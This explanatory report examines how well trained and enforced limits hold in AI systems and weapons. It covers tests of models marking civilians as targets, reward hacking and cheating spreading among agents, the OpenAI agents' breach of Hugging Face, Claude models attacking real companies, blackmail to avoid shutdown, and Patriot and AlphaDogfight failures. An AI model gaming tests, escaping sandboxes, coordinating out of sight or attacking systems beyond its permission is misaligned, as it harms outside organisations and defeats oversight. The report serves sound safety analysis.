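Developers try to stop models from using some of their abilities. A *trained limit* is only a tendency the model learned, such as refusing certain requests. An *enforced limit* comes from outside the learned system, through hardware, permissions, checking software or law. The team that retrained the tokamak controller without access to some of the magnetic coils used an enforced limit. If they had kept the coils connected and penalised the controller for straining them, the limit would have been a trained one.

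Training a model to refuse certain requests usually leaves it able to carry them out. The model learns to refuse requests that resemble its training examples, so it may not refuse an unusual one. An enforced limit does not depend on the model's tendencies in the same way, because a program without permission to send a message cannot send it even if it tries.

Enforced limits can fail too. AI companies often use a *classifier*, a separate program that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. It counts as enforcement because it is outside the model, but it is usually a trained system itself and makes mistakes. People also set permissions wrongly, and AI agents have attacked real computer systems during security tests.

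### The Vals AI targeting study

In November 2026, Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov published an experiment testing whether commercial models have either kind of limit for a military task. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) covers three settings based on the wars in Ukraine and Iran. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that the experiment included 14 models from eight developers.

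In the drone setting, models marked targets in pictures of an imaginary battlefield in eastern Ukraine. The researchers set up almost 200 camera views of the battlefield, which contained soldiers and armoured vehicles but also civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. In a longer survey task, models reported whether people were visible in a series of drone images. A simulated strike followed each positive report, and the model then saw the result. The last setting used real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a school stands next to a military complex. The images were taken before a US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children.

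Jaff and Ozerov report that the models usually complied and rarely refused. Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports what sounds like a lower figure, with about half of the models identifying targets straight away. Wilkins (2026), in *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers*, gives rates for some models. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 36%, and GPT-6 Astra 6%. Every model did so at least occasionally. These accounts are compatible, partly because a model that marked nothing may have found no target in the picture rather than refused.

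Reframing the task removed most of the refusals. No classifier blocked any request, so the only limits the researchers encountered were those trained into the models. Most models also continued with the survey after seeing casualties.

The models often marked civilians, ambulances and soldiers who were surrendering or badly wounded. In the Minab images, Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of 32 trials under the ordinary instructions, while three OpenAI models never marked it. Opus 5.5 may have failed to recognise the school, or it may have recognised it and marked it anyway. The study did not specifically measure targeting accuracy or compliance with the law of war, so it cannot distinguish poor image recognition from a weak limit on targeting. A commander would need to know the cause, because better image recognition would not fix a weak limit.

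The study provides strong evidence that safeguards are missing, but much weaker evidence about weapons. Most of the drone images were synthetic, and the researchers did not ask the models to decide on strikes, which models typically refuse to do. According to EconoTimes, Vals AI considered general-purpose models impractical for live targeting at the time, because they respond slowly and a drone can carry only limited computing power. Vals AI saw a more immediate danger in people using these models to label battlefield footage, which could then be used to train a smaller targeting system.

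Like the missile software in Yemen, this is mainly a case of misuse. Anthropic said that the tested examples violated its rules and that it was developing more safeguards, and OpenAI said it was working on its models' behaviour around drones. The models crossed their developers' limits because somebody asked them to, and nothing in the study suggests that a model looked for targets on its own.

### How far alignment training carries over

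If a model fails to refuse an unusual request, developers can train it on more requests, but this only helps if the training carries over to situations they did not include. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic with fictional dilemmas in which a model has a goal and an unethical way to achieve it, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

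Training Claude Sonnet 4 to avoid unethical actions worked better when the examples explained why those actions were wrong. The researchers first generated tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test, and trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI did not take the unethical option. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. They then trained it on responses in which the AI explained its ethical reasons more fully, which brought the rate down to about 3%.

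In another set of examples, a user faced the ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself had nothing to gain and no tools to misuse. These examples looked much less like the test, yet training on them achieved the same improvement as the best near-copies with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, misbehaviour on the test went back up to 19%.

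Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because earlier safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, while the test had the AI use software tools. In that unfamiliar setting, the model seems to have fallen back on patterns from its earliest training text, including science fiction about AIs that behave badly. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment.

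Training on near-copies of the test lowered the test score without lowering misbehaviour in separate audits, so a developer who saw only the score would have thought the problem solved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models.

Other evidence on how well alignment training generalises is also mixed. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not used, in longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic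 on what happens inside its models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two findings concern somewhat different problems. Chen and colleagues chose failures that researchers could already measure well, which gives a training method a definite target. A military user may put a model into situations nobody has written a test for. In those situations, Lindsey's judgement seems the safer guide, although *Teaching Claude Why* gives some reason to expect that broad training in reasons will generalize better than a list of forbidden acts.

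### What a developer can know before use

Before release, a developer can establish that a model has certain abilities by observing them, and can measure how often the model respects a limit under stated conditions. If a model refuses all of 3,000 varied requests that it ought to refuse, the developer can be 95% confident that it complies with fewer than about one in 1,000 requests of that kind. A million such requests could still produce up to about 1,000 failures.

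The more serious difficulty is that the calculation assumes the test requests are a fair sample of future ones. People who want a forbidden answer will look for unusual ways to ask, and the sample won't represent those requests. A model can also face a new situation without anyone trying to deceive it, as the agent with the unreliable guide did.

Some models can tell when they are being tested. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk by the researcher Neel Nanda, gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% for misbehaviour in tests that it recognised as tests. It might have behaved equally well in real use, but the score does not prove this. Reading what a model writes as it works can help, but may be becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers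 are therefore trying to examine models' internal activity directly.

More realistic trials catch more problems, but they can come late. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before letting it work widely as an agent inside the company. The most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Anthropic found long tasks on networked computers hard to reproduce in a short review. It reported that the final version was greatly improved but did not seem entirely free of reckless and deceptive behaviour.

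A developer can know much more about some enforced limits than about a model's learned capabilities. An engineer can check which tools and networks a model is connected to without understanding anything it has learned. Predicting what the model could do through those connections is harder, because it may have abilities the developer has not discovered.

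## Evidence from AI agents in tests and in use

Researchers have counted how often AI agents take shortcuts that their users would not want. In 2026, agents under test also broke into real computer systems several times. These intrusions are relevant to weapons because the agents' task was to build working attack tools.

### How often models game a task

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested leading models on eight tasks in which a model could score well by doing something the user would not want (specification gaming). In a data-entry task, one of the files the model needed was empty. The checking program checked only the answer's format, so a model could pass by inventing an answer. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the checking program and then summarised an article that did not exist.

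Two more tasks used easy and hard programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer. A sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. A customer service agent could send the link for rating its work to friendly customers but not to angry ones, and an email assistant could hide a message that recommended a rival assistant. The other two tasks were multiple-choice questions in which a wrong or unethical answer would earn more.

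Every model gamed at least some of the time in most of the eight settings. xAI's Grok 4 did it most, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did it least. These models date from 2025, so the ranking is a poor guide to current models.

The more lasting result is that gaming increased after training that rewards a model for reasoning its way to correct answers. The researchers compared four pairs of openly available models, before and after this training, and gaming rose in all four pairs, by between 32% and 170%. Rates rose by an average of 43% in non-coding settings and roughly quadrupled in coding settings. Some of this increase may reflect competence, because the less trained models sometimes could not get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

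More reasoning during the task also made gaming slightly more common. All six models tested this way gamed more at high effort than at low, though the error ranges overlapped for three of them.

Instructions reduced gaming. When the researchers told the models to skip any data-entry task they could not do, gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which still did it 7% of the time. Forbidding the specific trick almost ended the invalid sales but reduced gaming much less on the programming problems. In real use, whoever writes the instructions would have to know the trick in advance to forbid it, as Osei did with the cleaning robot.

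### Why the rates differ so much

Older figures vary even more widely. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports tests of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model gamed its score in 0.7% of runs on a broad set of software tasks and in over 30% of runs on a smaller set of research engineering tasks. On one of those research engineering tasks, it eventually gamed the score in every run.

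METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on the research tasks mainly because it could see the whole scoring program. This made the program easier to get around and may have prompted o3 to consider cheating. The research tasks may also have been harder. Misunderstanding the user's intent does not explain all the cases. After o3 had planned one of its cheats, METR asked it ten times whether the plan fitted that intent, and it answered "no" every time.

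Measured rates of cheating also depend on the instructions models receive and on how cheating is counted. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran 22 models on 23 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. With no instruction about cheating, the models tried to cheat on 33.0% of tasks, mostly by looking for published solutions or for the answer in the test equipment. Of the tasks they passed, 37.1% involved cheating. Earlier audits of the same collection of challenges had found cheating in only 0.3% of all records or 3.4% of successful ones.

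Part of the gap comes from counting failed attempts, which the earlier audit of successful runs left out. It also seems harsh to call every one of these searches cheating, since the researchers had given the models a web search tool and no rule against using it this way. Attempts fell to 18.6% when they added a plain rule, and to 8.5% with a stricter version that listed the forbidden acts and threatened automatic failure. Honest solutions rose from 26% of tasks to about 35%, so some of the cheating had been unnecessary.

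Some individual models behaved oddly, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 65% of tasks when given no rule, 9% with the plain rule and none with the stern one. Gemini 3 Flash's rate rose from 30% to 70% with the plain rule, then fell to zero with the stern one. Each model tried each task only once per condition, so some of the variation is probably noise.

The rate of gaming therefore depends on the model, the task, the instructions and the way gaming is counted. Neither METR's 0.7% nor the 33% in the security challenges applies directly to a weapons laboratory. Its engineers can still look for the conditions that made gaming common, especially a task with no honest solution and a scoring program that the agent can read.

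### How cheating spreads among agents

Most of these tests used one agent at a time. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not finish the task.

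Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence, which told team members that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When 68 agents working alone received that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of the 68 team members who did not receive it.

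Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. One likely reason is that even a rejected program shows other agents how to cheat.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours, with none of it labelled as accepted. Cheating rose from 11% of agents in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When honest agents posted warnings, it reached only 12%. In a separate experiment, warnings were much less effective when the system had labelled the cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the same cheat had no label.

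The evidence is less clear on how long the habit lasts. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% against 32%). But the difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, and in the large networks none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

Vaid registered the designs in advance and changed one thing at a time, so the evidence that exposure to cheating causes cheating is strong. The evidence is weaker on how often cheating would start on its own, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results also depend heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

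Zhang (2026), in *The Troy Moment*, found far less cheating on similar problems, where the forbidden act was editing a protected test file. Zhang told GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash that another agent had edited the file, and sometimes that the agent had been caught. None of the models did the same in 104 runs. The main experiment had three edits in 202 valid runs, all after a forged message claimed that someone in authority had given permission.

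Vaid also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which, like the other OpenAI models in that study, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The difference in results is therefore probably due to the setting, since Zhang's agents only heard about a cheat, while Vaid's saw working code marked as approved. Zhang ran each model no more than seven times in each condition, which is a very small sample, but both studies suggest that apparent permission influences agents more than example alone.

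A team of design agents could have the same problem. If one agent found a shape that scored well only because of a fault in the simulator, the shared record would list it as the best design so far, and the other agents would have good reason to build on it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Each agent had to exploit a program and retrieve a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they got past both limits, set up a message board, divided the work and searched other companies' systems for answers.

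Their main target was Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. They also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data.

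The test encouraged agents to keep trying. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no known solution. They made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already obtained their flags by cheating, but some kept going because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found its flag. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, and the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

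OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test equipment became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training rewarded some of these attempts. Unauthorised messages between agents also increased. The company thinks these habits may have carried over into the security test.

Some agents read the message board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the paused agent treated this as authorisation. Zhang's forged message worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in much the same way.

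Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents did. Like OpenAI's account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board.

### Four intrusions by Claude models

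OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents found in a review of 141,006 runs. In August the company found a fourth in records its first search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

The four incidents involved seven runs. Dividing seven by one of these totals would not give a rate of misbehaviour, because in many of the total runs the model may never have had both a route to the outside world and a reason to use it.

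All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic intended each exercise to stay inside a sealed simulation with a fictional target. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. They did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack.

| Model | What it did | What it harmed |
|---|---|---|
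| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Took user records from a live database and deleted at least one account |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | Ran code on 15 outside systems and entered a security company's database |
| An internal research model | Lost its target when the test machine shut down, then broke into a real company's system | Copied files and left remote-control software behind |
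| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Disabled its own target by accident, then entered an outsider's machine | Changed security settings and read one person's private information |

The repository removed the package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. The damage could easily have been worse, because Claude Mythos 5 had published its package where anyone could install it and was preparing another when its time ran out.

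### What the models did when a target looked real

Claude Opus 4.7 continued. It wrote in its reasoning that the website and its users were real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and the model could reach the site. Anthropic paused copies of the run and asked the model whether it had permission. It said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had given it, the model admitted every time that nobody had.

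Early on, Claude Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then returned to the view that it was in a simulation with a fake internet, partly because the date was 2026, and never seriously reconsidered. When security companies' systems installed the package, the model assumed they were part of the exercise.

Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified only 1% as real. So it could recognise the signs, but interpreted them differently once it was committed to a plan. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no proof that the model was knowingly dishonest.

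The internal research model tested whether its internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and attacked. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system off limits and ended the attack. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from its newest model having behaved best. By September, Anthropic had replayed the run many times from just before the model stopped, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the replays. It may have stopped in the original run by luck, although a model that is unlikely to stop within any ten actions might still stop eventually.

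The early version of Opus 4.6 rarely considered whether it was attacking outsiders, raising the possibility in about 1% of its reasoning. But it had first tried to abandon the task, and it tried again seven times when a fault in the test software kept it from quitting.

### Human error and the models' own part

People made serious mistakes in all these cases. Anthropic and its partner left a connection open, told the models it was closed, and failed to list the permitted targets. An internal team at OpenAI noticed agents using a message board and the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled an incident in early July did not grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) likewise reports that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

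Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have occurred if the exercises had been properly sealed. In July it called the first three closer to operational failures than to model failures. That view placed too little blame on the models, and Anthropic revised it in September.

Correcting the false information is one way to separate the two causes. When Anthropic edited Mythos 5's run to include stronger signs that the repository was real, the model mentioned that possibility 88% of the time, up from 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when a line in the output stated outright that the system was live and not a replica. Even then, in 22% of the replays it looked for a simulated repository instead. The false statement about internet access explains how the mistake began, but not why good evidence against it had so little effect.

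More evidence that the company was real did not change Opus 4.7's behavior, which is consistent with the model having already accepted that it was. A notice that access was not permitted cut its activity against the site from 69% of replays to 23%, and most of what remained was harmless reading. A firmer note from the operator stopped the activity altogether, so clear instructions would probably have prevented that attack.

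Anthropic also put several models in the same faulty situation, a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31%, Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12%. The setup contained the same human mistakes for every model, so the differences come from the models. The absolute figures are less reliable, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The newer models also did harm only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true this time.

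In a simplified copy of the OpenAI incident, none of Anthropic's production models attacked the imitation Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to game its rewards attacked it in 38% of runs. This is the best evidence that the small-scale cheating in the programming tests is related to the large intrusions. It shows that training a model to cheat can lead it to attack other systems, at least in a simulation, but not that this happened at OpenAI.

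Human error and a model's own contribution are not entirely separate, because people also choose how the model is trained. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5 and included exercises in accepting failure in only one. Its staff found the version without them more usable, so the company released that one. It now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

### Which limits the agents crossed

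In all five cases, the agents exceeded their designers' limits in scope by acting on systems they were never meant to touch. OpenAI's agents also outperformed their makers in one narrow respect, by finding flaws in barriers that OpenAI had tested and thought sound. Anthropic's models mostly used basic techniques over a connection that was already open.

OpenAI's agents also exceeded their limits in the method they used, because nobody expected separate test runs to organise themselves into a group. It is less clear that Mythos 5 did, because Anthropic is not sure whether publishing a package was the intended solution to the exercise. The model may have used an expected method in the wrong place.

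Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of its incidents. OpenAI's agents mostly tried to pass their test, which fit the wording of the task, but stealing the answers defeated OpenAI's purpose of testing their skill. Some agents drifted further and stopped working on their own tasks to collect access and passwords for the group, a goal that nobody had assigned but that grew out of an assigned one.

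The OpenAI incident meets the three conditions for the strong claim: the company had set a limit, the agents crossed it, and they did so because of how they pursued their goal. Anthropic's cases are weaker examples, because the limit existed mostly in the designers' minds and the models had false information about it. None of the five cases involved designing a physical weapon. An agent that designs a missile part with a fixed set of tools has far fewer ways to act on the world than one whose job is to break into computers.

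### How far the evidence reaches

In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), Uuk, Koivula and colleagues are more cautious about what the research supports. They grade 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control. Three of them separately judged whether each study measured what it was supposed to, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its results were likely to hold outside the experiment.

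They rated reward hacking "weakly plausible". Two studies found that it occurs and can develop from simple gaming into tampering with the reward itself, but the rates were low, and nobody had confirmed that it would arise under natural conditions. No study of any of the eight properties scored highly on whether its results would hold in real use. The grade describes the quality of the evidence and does not estimate probability.

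This is a fair judgement of the studies it covers, but they only concern systems available up to mid-2025. The intrusions of 2026 provide some of the missing evidence because they harmed real organisations. They still do not show what happens in ordinary use.

All the rates of gaming and cheating given here come from tests, usually of released models on artificial tasks. The intrusions happened in tests where OpenAI and Anthropic had left out safeguards that their customers' models have. Anthropic's models still had their safety training, but it failed to prevent the intrusions. OpenAI later found that its production instructions and software could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it tested. There is much less evidence from actual work, and it consists mainly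 of cases like the reckless behaviour that Anthropic saw when its staff began using Mythos Preview as an agent.

This should give civilian customers some reassurance. Military users may have less reason for it, because a model that refuses to attack computers is useless for building attack tools. Aires Tide's designers already used a model with specially configured guardrails. Tests without the usual safeguards may therefore be closer to some military work than to ordinary use.

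METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an investigation of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This conclusion is about what could happen and does not mean that METR found such a deployment.

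In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If METR is right, the risk could rise as models become more capable, even if they behave no worse.

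## Evidence from weapons in service and from military trials

Armed forces used highly automated weapons for decades before anyone tested an AI agent. Some of those weapons failed badly, and they were real, unlike Colonel Hamilton's hypothetical rogue drone. Investigators have described several of the failures in enough detail to examine their causes. The possible causes are a specification gap left by the designers, a perception error (the sensors reported something false), stale data (information that used to be right), an operator's mistake, and behaviour that training produced but nobody wrote. One accident can have several of these causes, but the last is possible only in machines that learn.

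### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A battery of Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, was guarding the air base there but never fired. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, traces the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

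When the radar picked up something that might be a Scud, the computer predicted where the object would appear next and searched only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer converted the count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the converted time fell behind by slightly less than a ten-millionth of a second with every tick.

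The losses added up for as long as the system stayed on. If e is the clock error and v is the target's speed, the range gate moves away from the target by

d = v × e

The distances that GAO gives correspond to a speed of about 2,000 metres a second.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
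| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After a battery had been running for about 20 hours, the target fell outside the radar's gate. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its radar searched in the wrong place.

Patriot's designers expected it to be used against Soviet aircraft in Europe, in batteries that moved often and ran for only a few hours at each site. The rounding error would hardly have mattered over such short runs. In Saudi Arabia, the Army put its batteries in permanent positions and left them on. The failure at Dhahran therefore came from a programming fault that became deadly because the designers' specification did not cover the way the Army used the weapon.

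People also missed chances to prevent the disaster. Two weeks earlier, Israel had sent the Army data showing that the range gate shifted by 20% after eight hours. Army engineers wrote a correction within days, but nobody used the data to calculate when the system would fail completely. Officials warned Patriot users about "very long run times" but didn't specify a length, because they assumed that nobody would run a battery for that long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock in 60 to 90 seconds. The corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack.

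The Patriot failure at Dhahran shows how an error too small to notice under the planned conditions can disable a weapon under other conditions. It does not support the idea that weapons go beyond their limits, because the Patriot did less than its makers intended.

### Friendly aircraft in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries fired when they should not have. In March, one shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

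The battery's computer labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

The computer classified missiles largely by how they flew. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. This was a specification gap, since the Army wanted a rule that would pick out Iraqi missiles and had one that also picked out a friendly jet coming in to land. The Cove, an Australian Army website, draws the lesson that automatic systems work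 within the parameters people give them.

The inquiry named seven other contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. A working IFF would have prevented the attack. The battery lacked the codes for a second type of IFF, and its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

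US Central Command gave more weight to the aircraft's IFF failure. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), it found that this failure led the system to misidentify the Tornado and that the crew had followed procedure. Both explanations can be true, because the IFF failure explains why this aircraft was in more danger than others that returned the same way, while the broad criteria explain why the computer mistook an aircraft that sent no IFF reply for a missile.

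In April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes the incident in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, he writes, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before firing. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which the system fires unless somebody stops it, and the first available launcher fired.

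The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the official conclusion that operators at two batteries and a command centre mistook the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training.

This Patriot case comes closest to a weapon exceeding a limit, because the weapon fired even though the officer meant to leave that decision to a human. But the officer's own order ended the standby that had kept it from firing, and once out of standby, Patriot behaved as its designers had built it to. The firing resulted from a perception error and a misunderstanding about what the order would do.

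The Army once limited Patriot more strictly. When it introduced the system in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode, partly because early studies had found the system unreliable in ambiguous situations. The mode worked against Scuds in 1991, when events moved too fast for people to control each step, and the Army came to depend on it. People, not the machine, relaxed this limit over the years.

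The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's whole record in the invasion. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, almost certainly with success each time. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. Those two losses were also 18% of Patriot's engagements (two out of eleven), according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory. Patriot's way of working suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly, much as the invented interceptor suits a closed stretch of sea but not a busy port.

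Similar mistakes still happen. New Lines Magazine recounts that in December 2024 a US Navy ship mistook an American Super Hornet for a Houthi missile and shot it down over the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected safely.

### An AI that flew straight at its opponent

Patriot's errors in 1991 and 2003 involved arithmetic and criteria that programmers had written and an investigator could read, not machine learning. The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 tested systems that learned to fight by practising.

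The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, invited eight teams to build AI pilots for simulated F-16s. In *AlphaDogfight Trials*, DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe the simulator they built for the contest at Johns Hopkins University. Falco, an agent from a small company called Heron Systems, won the contest. It had trained for about five weeks against 102 other agents in billions of dogfights. In the final it beat an experienced Air Force pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020).

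Falco usually turned at once towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Falco sometimes came within 100 feet of its opponent. Air Force training rules require pilots to stay at least 500 feet apart and forbid nearly head-on gun attacks.

Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains that the simulation did not contain the safety rules, so the AI was not overriding a built-in limit when it broke them. The article quotes the programme's manager as saying that both aircraft broke the rules routinely. The human pilot, who also broke them, thought he was still at a disadvantage, because years of obeying the rules had made him uncomfortable with attacks they forbade and the AI could exploit that.

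It is also unclear whether the designers wanted the rules to apply. The rules exist to prevent accidents in training and would not bind a pilot in a real fight. But keeping some distance makes sense in combat too, because a pilot who destroys an aircraft at very close range may fly into the wreckage. A designer who wanted the attacking aircraft to return would have to include that danger in the simulation or the score.

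Falco learned to respect a limit that the contest did include, a minimum altitude. Heron's agents had earlier gone below it in almost half of their defensive fights, and the company worked on this before the final. In the last round, Banger took the fight down towards the minimum, and Falco stayed above it. The same training method therefore produced an agent that kept to this limit but ignored two others, because its makers had asked only for the first.

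The 5–0 score is good evidence that Falco exceeded its makers in performance, though only in this simulator. Falco had perfect information about both aircraft, while Banger wore a virtual-reality headset, though it helped him that he did not have to endure the forces of hard turns. Neither side had to aim real bullets, because the simulator counted damage whenever a pilot held a narrow, 3,000-foot cone on the target. Human pilots already knew about the head-on attack and avoided it, so calling it "unforeseen" would be too strong. Banger said afterwards that in a real war he would love to have an autonomous aircraft take that shot.

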